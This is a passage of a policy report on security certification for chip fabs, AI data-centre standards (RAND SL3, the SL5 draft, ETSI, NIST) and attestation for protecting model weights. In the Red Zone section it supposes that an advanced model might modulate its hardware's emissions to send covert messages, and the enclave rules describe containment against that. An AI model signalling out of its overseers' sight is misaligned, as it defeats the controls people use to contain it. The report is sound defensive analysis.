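Many sites share their buildings, and the MSSR requires the barriers to separate the certified work from everything else. Perumal's company occupies three floors of a rented six-storey building, and only two of them are in scope. Toppan's building serves many customers, but Caffrey includes only the masks made for NXP in the scope. BSI (2024) certified a GlobalFoundries site in Singapore with four fab buildings and five ancillary buildings, and specified which buildings and floors the evaluation covered. A wall between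 two tenants may matter more than the fence outside, so assessors need to walk the boundary of the certified area.

### Networks, privileged accounts and design data

The MSSR uses "development" for every step up to delivery, so its rules for development networks also apply to a fab's production network. The operator must separate this network from others, physically or with software and firewalls, and minimise traffic through its entry point. The rules prohibit wireless connections and allow only devices that the operator controls.

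Administrators are a particular risk because they can often override other controls. The operator must grant special privileges only to people who need them, and must formally approve and record each one. Management must review access rights regularly, for example every six months. The operator should divide the administration of networks, servers and applications among different people. Administrators should not be able to access the logs of their own activity, and someone else should check those logs at least once a month. An assessor can ask for records of the last few monthly checks and see whether anyone followed up on unusual entries.

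The rules on remote access contradict each other. A chapter on remote work lets employees use sensitive information at a location the company has approved. In one arrangement, their device only shows the screen of a machine at the secure site and stores nothing. In another, they use a laptop that never goes online away from the site. But an earlier paragraph forbids remote access to any network that processes sensitive information. ENISA's edition has an older chapter on mobile computing and teleworking where the remote work chapter now appears, so the ban is probably left over from before the revision. Until the contradiction is resolved, a site should get its certifier's agreement before relying on the newer chapter.

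Nobody may work on critical information, or change firewalls, user accounts or access controls, from a remote workplace.

Customers' design files must be encrypted and signed whenever they move. At the fab, sensitive files must stay on isolated systems, away from ordinary office applications. A site can also reduce risk by holding less data. Caffrey writes that Toppan receives encrypted data from NXP and stores none of it once the masks are finished. At the Singapore plant, the customer controls the server that holds its chips' serial numbers, while the plant provides the isolated network and physical security.

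### Maintenance, incidents and continuity

Changes to important systems must go through a documented process that includes testing and formal approval. In production, the operator should define service windows so that staff can install updates on machines that normally run continuously. The operator should give suppliers access only for support and only for as long as they need it, and should monitor what they do.

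Employees and contractors must report suspected weaknesses as well as incidents, and every report goes to the site's security manager. An assessor should be wary of a large fab that has no incidents on record, because its staff may not be reporting them.

The continuity controls are mainly meant to keep the site secure during an emergency. Locks, cameras and logs have to keep working through a fire or a power cut. Suggested measures include extra guards and automatic shutdown of computer systems. One paragraph also requires contingency plans for production and supply chains, but the overall objective is to protect the product, and a fab can meet that objective even if production stops. A buyer worried about sabotage that delays AI chips would need stronger requirements.

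### Following a mask set and a wafer lot

The example below follows one product from its set of masks to a lot (a batch of wafers that move through the fab together) to show how the controls work in combination. It combines the MSSR's rules with practices at Toppan's mask shop and the Singapore plant.

Most steps on such a route have certified sites. BSI (2023) certified a mask maker in Dresden, a joint venture between GlobalFoundries and Toppan, until August 2025. BSI (2025) certified three Amkor sites in Taiwan for later steps, including wafer testing, storage and the transfer of security products between two of the sites.

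The last column lists records an assessor could request. Some come directly from the MSSR or the site documents, and others are records the control would normally produce.

| Hand-over | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Design file, from customer to mask shop | The customer encrypts and signs the file. The mask shop keeps no copy after it makes the masks. | Signature check, transfer log, deletion record |
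| Masks, from mask shop to fab | Each mask has a unique ID and travels in a sealed box. Two people accompany it. | Advance notice of the seal numbers, contents, route and driver; the fab's confirmation of receipt |
| Masks and wafers, from storage to the production line | The tracking system allows only the planned process steps, in the planned order. | Log of each transfer; the lot's history by machine, recipe and time |
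| Finished wafers, from fab to the solder-contact plant | Warehouse staff compare the delivery with the packing list before they accept it. | Goods-received note; matching counts at both companies |
| Wafers, through the plant | An operator scans the lot's barcode, and staff account for every wafer at each stage. | Lot ID, the process sheet that travels with the lot, the count at each stage |
| Wafers, from the plant to the test site | Guards check the customer's carrier before it collects the lot. | Collection record; registration on arrival |
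| Rejects and scrap, from any site to destruction | Staff destroy the pieces under supervision and reconcile the number with the production records. | Piece count, camera recording, signed destruction record |

An assessor could pick a finished lot and trace it backwards. If 25 wafers entered a stage and 24 left, a scrap record should account for the missing one, and the destruction log should list the same wafer.

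The MSSR requires that the recipient can tell whether anyone has stolen or tampered with the shipment. The sealed boxes and two-person crews it describes are examples, not fixed rules. A security chip can travel without special transport security if it can protect itself and the recipient can be certain where the shipment came from.

A fab must handle scrap as carefully as good wafers and destroy it so that nobody can learn about the product from the remains. The Joint Interpretation Library gives the example of a rolling mill that cuts every edge of every chip three times. Staff can also shred masks or etch the pattern off them. Caffrey's mask shop wipes and reworks faulty items, but it destroys ROM masks, which carry a program that the fab builds permanently into the chip.

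This tracking detects missing items well but altered ones less well, because a wafer that went through a manipulated machine would still appear in every count. The MSSR addresses this with controls on recipes and tools, but site documents differ on whether the integrity of the machines is itself an asset. Caffrey lists the integrity of the mask-making tools among the assets. Perumal, like Fei at Hua Hong, leaves the integrity of production machines out of its definition of assets, though the plant has procedures to protect it.

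### Machines from outside suppliers

A fab making AI chips would face the same checklist, but some parts would be harder to satisfy. A leading-edge fab depends on many specialised machines, and the manufacturers' engineers often need to diagnose faults quickly, sometimes remotely. Delays are expensive. Design & Reuse's *How the semiconductor industry is grappling with cybersecurity threats* (2025) values a single wafer for AI and other high-end chips at more than $20,000. It also lists a virus that spread among TSMC's production machines in 2018 as one of several costly incidents in the industry.

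The MSSR's remote-work chapter mainly covers a company's own staff and approved devices. It does not describe how dozens of suppliers should connect to the machines they supplied. Applied strictly, the network rules would keep a supplier's own laptop off the production network and forbid any remote connection to a network holding critical design data. The fab could put the machines on separate networks without such data, or give suppliers a fab-owned device and have an employee open and watch every session. The fab's Site Security Target should specify the arrangement, because otherwise the assessor will have little to check it against.

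SEMI, the trade association for the chip industry's suppliers, published two cybersecurity standards for fab machines in 2022. TSMC initiated the first, SEMI E187 ("Specification for Cybersecurity of Fab Equipment"), and helped SEMI establish it. It covers a new machine's operating system, network security, protection against malware and security logs. SEMI E188 covers checks for malware and known flaws when suppliers deliver, install or service a machine. Both standards are voluntary unless a fab writes them into its purchase contracts, and neither certifies a fab. An AI fab could cover the areas that the MSSR treats as optional by requiring both standards.

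Fabs keep equipment for many years, so securing new machines solves only part of the problem. Terence Liu, who heads the security company TXOne Networks, told Manufacturing Dive that companies in the industry first divided their networks and used "virtual patching", which blocks attacks on a known flaw without changing the machine's software, and later began to inspect equipment and devices before they entered the fab. Liu has an interest in this approach because TXOne supplies TSMC and sells products of this kind, but the approach suits machines whose software the fab cannot easily update.

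The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a broader approach in February 2025, when it released a draft profile that adapts its general Cybersecurity Framework to semiconductor manufacturing. The profile is voluntary and does not lead to a certificate. Electronic Design's *Enhance Semiconductor Manufacturing Cybersecurity Through NIST’s CSF 2.0 Community Profile* suggests that a fab could start by using tools that observe network traffic to list every machine without disrupting production. The fab would then record each machine's software and known flaws, and fix the most exploitable and important flaws first. Some machines may still run Windows XP or Windows 2000, which no longer receive support. An inventory like this would give a site assessor useful evidence, although the MSSR does not require one in this form.

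### Production volume and advanced packaging

BSI's certificates show which products the assessors considered. BSI (2024), a certificate valid until July 2026, describes Samsung's P3 factory line in Pyeongtaek as part of the production flow for chips in smart cards and similar contactless devices. Assessors judging the same kind of fab for AI accelerators would have to consider different quantities, values and routes.

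High volume makes manual checks harder, so a busy AI fab would probably need automated checks for most hand-overs. Someone who can edit the tracking system's records can hide a theft, so the system also becomes a target. Controls on its administrators and their logs would matter more than in a plant where people count the wafers.

Packaging is harder still, because it combines parts from different companies, such as processor dies and memory stacks. Under the MSSR, a site needs procedures for checking the integrity and origin of imported parts, and it should inspect parts from untrusted sources if altering them could compromise the product. Assessors of an AI packaging plant would therefore need to ask how staff identify a genuine memory stack and what they do with any stack that fails the check.

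For devices with protective casings, assessors visit the sites that matter most for security, including those for development, final assembly and the first loading of secret keys. The MSSR does not require them to visit every component factory. Applying the same approach to AI accelerators could leave the memory plants unvisited, and the packaging plant's incoming inspection would then have to catch any tampering at those plants.

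A packaging site can update its security documents to cover new work. The revision history of *Site Security Target for ASE ChungLi Lite* (Hsu, 2023) shows that ASE, a Taiwanese packaging company, updated the document in December 2023 to add solder bumping and a method of packaging chips while they are still part of the wafer. ASE also revised its scrap process in that version. An AI packaging plant would need a similar update to cover stacked memory and multi-chip packages, including how staff count and destroy a package when only one of its chips is faulty.

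Transport would also need stricter rules, since accelerators may not qualify for the exception for self-protecting chips. The MSSR gives the example of having someone stay with the product for the whole journey, except while it is locked in an aircraft. For dies that travel from Arizona to Taiwan for packaging, assessors would have to check the trucks, airports and warehouses at both ends.

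## Writing a security standard for AI data centres

Because BSI's site procedure fits data centres poorly, several groups have started afresh on standards designed for data centres. They argue that a site holding a leading model's weights has assets, networks and attackers that the writers of existing standards did not have in mind. They also consider the work urgent, because some protections have to go into buildings and chips years before anyone uses them.

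### What current data-centre certificates examine

Data-centre operators already have several standards to choose from. ISO/IEC 22237, an international series, covers a data centre's construction, power, cooling, cabling and physical security systems. It grades a facility's availability (how well its power and cooling survive a failure) and its protection against intruders, fire and other hazards. TIA-942, from the US Telecommunications Industry Association, has a similar scope and rates sites from 1 to 4. At a site rated 4, a single fault in the power or cooling should not stop the computers.

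ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 cover how a company manages security. ISO/IEC 27001 lets a data-centre company, like a fab, choose most of its own controls. SOC 2 is, strictly speaking, an accountant's report rather than a certificate. The accountant compares a service provider's controls with criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The security criteria are compulsory, and the provider can add others, such as availability or confidentiality. For a "Type 2" report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months, which a single site visit cannot establish.

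These schemes give a customer renting servers useful assurance, mainly that the machines will keep running and that strangers cannot walk in. The customer still has to check who or what holds the certificate. The British Standards Institution, which shares the initials BSI with the German agency, launched a certification mark for data centres in January 2026. Its *Mark of Trust launched to meet global surge for data centers* (2026) announces a certificate for BK Gulf, a contractor that builds data centres in the Middle East. The certificate shows that BK Gulf's engineering and project management meet ISO/IEC 22237-1. It is not tied to any one project, so it does not show whether a particular building is secure. The mark also has a version for facilities, with modules on subjects from business continuity to water use.

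None of these standards specifically requires an assessor to find every copy of a model's weights or to check who can load new firmware onto hundreds of thousands of processors. An operator could meet all four without any outsider having worked out how a thief would steal a model.

### Where existing standards fall short

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026), a report by the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, surveys widely used standards, including ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2, several NIST publications and the control lists of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. It covers data centres that one company owns and uses to train frontier models. It excludes cloud sites with many customers and sites that only run finished models.

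The Foundation for American Innovation's main finding is that the most common standards were not designed for AI training. It regards many of their controls as the groundwork for an AI standard, and looks for where the existing standards' assumptions fail.

Security staff who monitor an ordinary data centre's network concentrate on the traffic that enters and leaves. In a training cluster, the heaviest traffic runs between the accelerators, which constantly exchange results. This internal network has no natural place for a firewall, and its traffic may be too heavy for the usual monitoring tools.

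Checkpoints also fit poorly into the usual security categories. An auditor might reasonably class them as backups, but a thief can run the model from one, and an attacker who alters one can corrupt the training run that resumes from it. The Foundation recommends treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system.

The management plane consists of the controllers, networks and software that staff use to administer servers, firmware and jobs. An attacker who takes it over could spread through the whole cluster, so the Foundation wants operators to isolate it and give it their highest level of protection. Containing a detected attack may mean halting an expensive training run, so the Foundation recommends that operators prepare separate plans for stolen weights, altered checkpoints and poisoned training data.

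The report also identifies gaps in building and supply-chain security. A few vendors make most of the specialised hardware, so buyers have little power to demand better security. Current data-centre standards rarely include adequate controls on electromagnetic emissions except for classified work. Operational technology (OT), the systems that control power, cooling and other building equipment, becomes a more important target when the attacker is a state.

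AI companies can treat their sites as ordinary data centres or improvise their own controls. The best argument for a new standard is probably that neither approach lets outsiders assess sites consistently. If two companies both claimed strong protection for their model weights, a government or customer would have no common list of requirements to compare them against.

The Foundation proposes adapting NIST SP 800-53, a general catalogue of controls that US government agencies and their contractors already use, rather than starting from nothing. The adaptation would take the form of an overlay, a set of additions and changes that fits the catalogue to one kind of system. For example, one control in the catalogue requires an organisation to install mantraps but doesn't specify where. An overlay can specify the locations. Assessors who know the catalogue would only have to learn the differences.

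### How RAND chose the controls for SL3

RAND and the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that Thiergart co-leads, have both taken this approach. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, has 262 controls adapted from SP 800-53. They are meant to protect model weights against organised cybercrime and insiders.

RAND matched the controls to 31 attack vectors that it rates as highly feasible. An assessor can therefore see why each control is included, and a control that stops none of these attacks has no obvious place in the framework. RAND's 2024 report listed 38 attack vectors. The shorter list suggests that RAND left out attacks that criminals and insiders could rarely carry out, though it may also have regrouped some.

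RAND also designed the controls so that a company could introduce them in steps within six to 12 months, which effectively excludes anything that depends on a new building or a redesigned chip. SL3 is therefore the more useful framework for data centres already in operation, such as the one in New Carlisle. However, it is not designed to stop attacks by the intelligence agencies that RAND places at SL4 and SL5.

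### Why the SL5 draft starts with the slowest work

The SL5 Task Force published version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) as a preliminary draft in March. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding that they need it. The task force therefore began with the measures that take longest, such as shielded rooms, secure chips and a programme for vetting staff, which companies have to start before that decision, and left software settings for later.

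The problem is clearest with chips. A designer has to build security features into an accelerator before "tapeout", when the finished layout goes to the fab. A data-centre company that asks for them after the chip is on sale has to wait for a later generation. The draft therefore tells buyers to give chip companies their requirements while the design can still change.

The attacker in SL5 is far stronger than the one in SL3. Thiergart and colleagues describe an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and knowledge well ahead of public research. Their main example of a site that needs SL5 is an AI company close to automating its own research. They aim to protect the integrity and availability of models as well as their secrecy, which goes beyond the theft of weights that RAND considered in 2024.

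Version 0.1 has 43 controls in 10 of SP 800-53's families. The number is small because the draft covers only the slow work and relies on existing US government baselines for the rest. Fourteen controls concern suppliers and purchasing, and ten of those mainly refer the reader to NIST's supply-chain guide, SP 800-161. Only three controls are in the physical family because most construction rules are in a separate chapter.

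The draft's acknowledgements list the head of security at OpenAI, the deputy head of security at Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency. Thiergart and colleagues caution that those listed do not necessarily endorse the whole document, but the list suggests that the drafters tested their ideas on people who would have to apply them.

### What a weight enclave does

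The draft's central idea is the weight enclave, an isolated part of the network that contains the protected models and every system with direct access to them. Training, fine-tuning and running a protected model all take place inside it. Each enclave has to be in a single building or on a single campus.

The enclave sits inside a larger SL5 network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. In this larger network, researchers can try out code before it has passed a full human review, as long as it runs in a confined environment. Inside the enclave, nobody may write and run code interactively, and only tested and cryptographically signed programs can run.

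A device at the enclave's edge limits how fast data can leave. The limit has to be in hardware, so an attacker who takes over the software cannot raise it. It can slow the theft of a model's weights without blocking normal use because the weights are usually much larger than the answers people need from the model.

Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact limit open. Copying a two-terabyte model would take about six months at one megabit per second, but less than two days at 100 megabits per second. The slower connection could still carry about 30,000 tokens of answers per second, since a token of text takes up roughly four bytes.

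The draft suggests ways to work within a low output limit. A model's working notes can stay in the enclave while only the final answer leaves, or the model can send out a short plan for an experiment that a weaker model carries out. If a company needs outputs that approach the size of the weights, the method fails and the company has to find other controls.

Because an SL5 network lacks outside connections, a company also could not use it to sell public access to a model. The draft is designed for internal research, so a company that also wants to serve customers would need a separate arrangement.

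Training across several sites would be difficult. Direct network connections between enclaves are not allowed, and any transfer above the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites training a model together could exchange updates by drive once a day. They acknowledge that some distributed training may be impossible under these rules, and they leave open whether strong encryption could make a long-distance connection safe enough.

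### Adapting the rules for rooms that hold classified information

The task force based its requirements for the building on Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), which sets the US rules for rooms where people handle highly classified intelligence, known as sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). Because an AI company's secrets are not normally classified, the draft replaces classified information with protected models and related secrets, and the government clearance with a private vetting level. It also has the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approve the facility.

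The secure areas are called Red Zones, and every machine or workstation on the SL5 network has to be in one. Offices from which researchers use the network therefore need Red Zones too. A company with a data centre in Indiana and engineers using the network from San Francisco would need Red Zones in both places, and an assessor who visited only the data centre would miss part of the site.

A Red Zone's walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that muffles conversation. The draft forbids windows unless a safety code requires them, and those windows must stay shut and block radio signals and outside views. Equipment in these areas must not contain wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Radio shielding and separate power conditioning stop outsiders from learning about the computations by measuring stray signals or changes in electricity use. The US government calls this kind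 of protection TEMPEST.

Machines that handle the weights need another layer of shielding, a rack that weakens signals by 100 decibels (a factor of ten billion in power) across a wide range of frequencies. This inner layer is partly a precaution against the AI itself, since Thiergart and colleagues think an advanced model might be able to vary its hardware's emissions to send messages. They have not settled whether every rack needs the full 100 decibels.

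The SL5 draft is stricter about cabling than ICD 705, which sets the rules for SCIFs. It requires hardened conduits and alarms for all traffic that leaves a Red Zone from a weight enclave, even when the traffic is encrypted, whereas ICD 705 requires protected cable routes only for unencrypted traffic.

Two features weaken the draft standard as a basis for certification. A company can apply a smaller part of ICD 705 if it is mainly worried about theft of weights and keys, or a larger part if it is also worried about sabotage or theft of research ideas, so two sites could claim SL5 after building to different requirements. The company also approves its own facility, so an SL5 approval under this draft would not be an independent finding. Thiergart and colleagues raise this problem and leave open whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

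### SL3 and SL5 compared

SL3 and SL5 are most similar in their treatment of insiders and differ most in construction and hardware. The middle column of this table is based on the attackers that RAND assigns to SL3, not on the wording of individual controls.

| Subject | What an SL3 site has to stop | What the SL5 draft requires |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | A burglar, or a former employee who tries to get back in | Layers of fences and controlled areas around a sealed Red Zone; a response to alarms within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its secrets |
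| Access | An employee who misuses a login, or a criminal who steals one | Mantraps at every entrance; two authorised people present at all times; two approvals for critical operations on weights |
| Personnel | A disgruntled or bribed employee, or an industrial spy | Five vetting levels, with interviews at the top two; repeat checks every 13 to 18 months |
| Emanations | Probably a low priority, because few criminals could exploit them | Shielded rooms, power conditioning and shielded racks |
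| OT | Criminals who disrupt power or cooling, though RAND's levels concern stolen weights | No specific controls; the separation of shared power and cooling is an open question |
| Network egress | Someone who copies the weights out over the internet | No outside connections; a hardware limit on data leaving the enclave |
| Hardware intake | Counterfeit parts, or parts that a criminal has altered | Security features in the purchase contract; tests on a sample of accelerators; physical inspection of critical parts, for example with X-rays |

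The personnel rules would change daily work the most. Only people at the highest vetting level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and even they need a second authorised person there. Everyone else, including a technician replacing a faulty cable, needs an escort from that level. A large cluster needs constant repairs, so the operator would have to vet many technicians to the top level or employ many escorts.

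To vet candidates, the company has them fill in a private version of the SF-86, the US government's disclosure form for security clearances, but it can check their answers only against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. Laws in California and Illinois also restrict how it can monitor staff afterwards. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against the attacker they describe, and suggest that companies may need government help. SL3 avoids much of this problem because the insiders it considers are less likely to have an intelligence agency behind them.

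Hardware intake also depends on things outside the operator's control. A buyer can test a sample of accelerators to see whether they keep their memory private and reject unsigned firmware, but these tests would probably miss a well-hidden change made in the fab. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such a hardware backdoor could bypass every other control, and they want chip companies to use anti-tamper measures throughout design and manufacture. The draft does not ask for a Common Criteria site certificate from the fab, although this would be one way to get evidence about the manufacturing stage.

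### The drone strikes in the Gulf

Neither framework covers military strikes such as Iran's attack on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf on 1 March 2026. SL3 is meant to stop criminals and insiders. The SL5 draft, published the same month as the attack, lists availability among its aims and predicts that states will try to hold back their rivals, but it has no controls against drones, missiles or explosions. Its physical measures are meant to stop signals from leaking and to keep out intruders, for example with guards who answer an alarm within five minutes.

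An operator cannot run its own air defences, but a standard could still set useful requirements for a data centre's location, the strength of its roof, the distance between its generators, and how quickly training must resume elsewhere.

But recovery at another site conflicts with the secrecy rules. The operator would need a recent checkpoint there, and each extra copy of the weights gives thieves another target. Under the SL5 draft, the second site would need its own weight enclave, and staff would have to deliver each checkpoint on encrypted drives. A company that delivered checkpoints weekly could lose up to a week of training. A future version of the standard should specify how much lost training is acceptable, because companies will otherwise balance recovery against secrecy differently.

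### Official work in the United States and Europe

The US government has asked for a standard but has not yet issued one. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) traces the current policy to the White House's *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), which treats data-centre construction as a matter of national security. The plan calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, according to NIST's workshop notice *Securing AI Data Center* (2026). IAPS had recommended that NIST's computer security division write the standard with the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the departments of defence and homeland security.

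NIST held the workshop online on 22 and 23 July 2026, and CAISI and the defence department's supercomputing programme helped to organise it. The agenda (NIST, 2026) put the main proposals in one session. Thiergart presented SL5, Jair Aguirre of RAND presented SL3 a month before its publication, and Bennett Tomlinson of CAISI presented a framework for an AI data-centre security standard. The government may therefore write a third document, although CAISI could also build on the other two. By October, the trade publication ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* referred to NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears to be CAISI under a new name.

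Other speakers took up subjects the SL5 draft had left open. Luis Cosio of the SL5 Task Force presented "AI705", an overlay that adapts ICD 705 to AI data centres and offices. The draft had suggested that such an overlay might be necessary. In a second-day session on building systems and construction, Grant Bartlett of the company SMET.ai spoke about protecting computers, power and cooling against states and other attackers. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) concentrates on the computing environment.

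Europe has a finished document, but its scope is narrower. On 2 June 2026, the European standards organisation ETSI announced its specification TS 104 033, which it described as a security baseline for the platforms on which AI models train and run (ETSI, 2026). The full text, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), is for the designers of those platforms. It covers access control, data protection, secure start-up, logs and recovery, but has no chapters on walls, guards, staff vetting, power or cooling.

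The specification addresses some of the gaps that the Foundation for American Innovation found. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* lists a ban on remote access to the most powerful administrator accounts, isolation between customers who share an accelerator, and a way to resume training after a failure or cyberattack. The platform must also support a "Model Bill of Materials", a verifiable record of how developers built and trained a model. The isolation requirement is useful because the Foundation's analysis assumed a single owner and user.

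An assessor could use TS 104 033 to examine the computers in a data centre and ISO/IEC 22237 to examine the building. That combination would still leave out vetting, emissions and the inspection of incoming hardware. It would also divide the work between two assessments, and someone would have to check that at least one of them covered the management network.

### Whether SL5 is too expensive or too slow

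Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate the cost of building for SL5, so a company considering it has no published budget to work from. Shielding, extra guards and escorts would certainly be expensive, but the effect on research could matter more. Engineers who have to test and sign every program before it reaches the weights will work more slowly than competitors who do not have to, and a limit on distributed training could force a company to build one very large site instead of several smaller ones.

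The design reduces this burden by applying the strictest rules to a small area. Less sensitive models and most experiments can stay outside the weight enclave. A company can also build the rooms and order the chips now, then wait to operate at SL5 until its models justify the stricter rules. Building early makes sense if retrofitting would be much more expensive, which seems likely for shielding, or impossible, which seems to be the case for features inside a chip. It makes less sense for a company that doubts its models will ever attract the attackers SL5 is meant to stop.

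The objection about time is harder to answer, because more money would not let a company meet all of the draft's requirements today. Thiergart and colleagues judge that commercial accelerators do not yet meet their requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, relies on a protected environment in the server's main processor to keep its memory private. The makers of commercial accelerators also do not design them to resist physical attacks. The draft also requires companies to screen incoming data for hidden attacks on their models, but no known method works reliably against a sophisticated attacker.

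One answer is to narrow the task. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for sites that only run finished models, which RAND believes builders could start now. Another answer is to speed up the work with public support. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5, partly because AI models will make less capable attackers more dangerous. While the slower work continues, a company that adopts SL3 within a year gains protection against criminals and many insiders.

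These answers justify starting on SL5 early, but the 2028 or 2029 target is still at risk because it depends on chip designs that outside companies control and on research that may not succeed.

### Whether any site has been certified

No data centre appears to have been certified to SL3 or SL5 as of October 2026. The SL5 draft is incomplete, and it provides for approval by the company's own security officer, which would not produce an independent certificate. SL3 is closer to ready for use, but it is very new. A company that started on the day RAND published the framework and kept to RAND's schedule would finish between late February and late August 2027. It would still need an assessor with the authority to certify the result.

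## Putting the assurance in hardware and software

A certificate for an AI data centre, once someone issues one, will describe what assessors found on their visit. Another approach is to have a server's processors sign a report on the software they have loaded. The owner of a model releases the key to its weights only after checking that report.

### Why evidence from the machine could beat an audit

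GlobalFoundries' Dresden plant goes about two years between evaluations. Over the same interval, a data centre's firmware, staff and network settings could all change many times without any change to its certificate. Attestation produces new evidence each time a protected program starts. If an administrator has changed the software since the last start, the report changes too, and the owner can withhold the key.

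Attestation also scales better than site visits. Assessors can examine only a sample of the hundreds of thousands of processors in a large AI data centre, but a program can check a signed report from each one. The owner can run that program from another country, without relying on the operator's answers.

Assurance built into hardware and software matters most when the data centre's operator is the suspected thief. Site certification works when the company running the site wants to protect what is inside. An AI company that sends its model to a customer's data centre cannot count on the customer to do so, and needs to keep the weights secret from the people who run the machines. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, verifying evidence and releasing keys "replace direct platform trust".

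RAND (2024) listed confidential computing among the measures that AI companies should adopt first. None of those measures was in wide use at the time, though RAND thought companies could introduce all of them within a year. In later research cited by VentureBeat, the Confidential Computing Consortium (an industry group) and the research firm IDC found that 18% of organisations used confidential computing in production and another 57% were piloting it. The figures cover confidential computing in general, so they do not measure how many AI companies use it to protect their weights.

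### How a server gets the key

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes a server with an Intel main processor (CPU) and Nvidia accelerators (GPUs). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) calls the protected area a trusted execution environment (TEE). On the CPU, this is a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the CPU encrypts so that the host's own software can neither read nor alter it. Starting a protected model on such a server takes five steps:

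1. Each processor holds a secret key. The manufacturer vouches for it with a chain of certificates that leads back to the manufacturer's own root key, so a verifier can confirm that a signature came from a genuine Intel or Nvidia chip.
2. When the virtual machine starts, the hardware measures its software. The measurement is a short digital fingerprint, which comes out differently if anyone changes the software.
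3. The verifier sends a challenge, a random number for one use only. The reports have to include it, so an attacker cannot send an old report from an honest start.
4. The CPU signs a report on the virtual machine, and the GPU signs a report on itself. The verifier checks the signatures and certificates, looks for keys that the manufacturers have revoked, and compares the measurements with an approved list.
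5. If everything matches, the verifier releases the decryption key for the weights to that virtual machine.

The hardware also encrypts data travelling between the CPU and the GPUs and, in servers with several GPUs, from one GPU to another, so someone who taps those links should see only encrypted data.

The measurement changes after a harmless update as well as after an attack. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* warns that changes to the software or its settings can alter the evidence, and therefore whether the key is released. A company that patches the program running its model has to approve the new measurement first, or its own servers may lose access to the key.

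NVIDIA divides responsibility among several parties so that none of them has full control. The table shows the four most relevant to a data centre.

| Party | What it controls | What the design withholds from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The weights, the approved software and the conditions for releasing the key | The customer's stored data, infrastructure and logs |
| Customer that owns the data | Which data goes in, where the answers go and how long anyone keeps them | Readable weights and their keys |
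| Data-centre operator | The physical servers, firmware, network and storage | Readable weights, their keys and the contents of protected memory |
| Key-release authority | The approved measurements and the rules for releasing keys | Administrative access to the servers, by default |

The operator can still switch a server off or block its network connection. NVIDIA does not claim that confidential computing prevents this, so a buyer worried about sabotage would still need evidence about the site's power, cooling and staff.

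### What the signed reports leave out

With attestation, a model's owner doesn't have to trust the operator as much, but must rely more on chip companies. CENSUS, a security firm, tested attestation on Google Cloud servers with Intel processors and Nvidia H100 GPUs. The basic process worked, but the firm could not independently verify the firmware that the process depends on. It also found that the way the hardware signs reports concentrates trust in the vendors.

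Using a different verifier removes only part of this dependence. Intel's verification service can check a GPU's report locally, but it still gets its reference values and revocation data from Nvidia. Cohere, an AI company, gives customers a program to run on their own machines, which checks the evidence from an AMD processor but relies on Nvidia to check the GPU. Nvidia therefore makes the GPU and helps to check its reports. In BSI's certification of UMC's fab, by contrast, the applicant, the laboratory and the certifier were three separate organisations.

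Clusters are harder to attest than single servers. On Nvidia's B300 systems, several customers can use separate groups of GPUs connected by a shared internal network. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that a customer can verify the CPU's evidence, the GPU's protected mode and some signs that the network is healthy. The customer cannot yet verify the program that manages the network, its configuration, or the routing tables that determine where data goes.

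Another weakness is that the measurement records only what the server loaded at launch. It does not change if an attacker later exploits a flaw in the running program, and a long training run might go for weeks without a new launch. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a public draft from a US non-profit research organisation, covers attestation that continues after launch and includes controls for AI workloads and safeguards against replayed evidence.

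Attestation also covers only the protected computation. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs limit their analysis of confidential computing to when a model is producing answers, which excludes, for example, insecure backups of the weights. A thief could steal an unencrypted checkpoint from another server without defeating attestation.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open standard in September 2026 for developers whose models run on other people's servers. Its chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, says the standard "protects the model from the customer". Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* explains that some customers insist on running a model on infrastructure they control, such as a cloud within their own country. Once the weights leave the developer's data centre, the developer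 has a contract but no technical way to enforce it.

The developer first signs a list of conditions that the customer's server must meet. To start the model, the protected program asks a key broker for a challenge. The CPU's evidence, and the GPU's if the developer requires it, links the challenge, the measurement of the program and a temporary encryption key for that launch. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and age of the evidence. If every check passes, it encrypts the key that decrypts the weights so that only this program can use it.

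The developer can withdraw access if the conditions change. The broker hands out keys when the model starts, so a withdrawal would presumably take effect at the next start.

OPAQUE says it tested the exchange with one Nvidia H100 and with AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds, according to Help Net Security. This is some evidence that the method works on real equipment, but it comes from the company that wrote the standard, and a test on one H100 reveals little about a cluster with thousands of GPUs. Two independent builds of OPAQUE's software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. This helps users check that nobody altered the kit between the source code and the finished package, but it does not test whether the design is secure.

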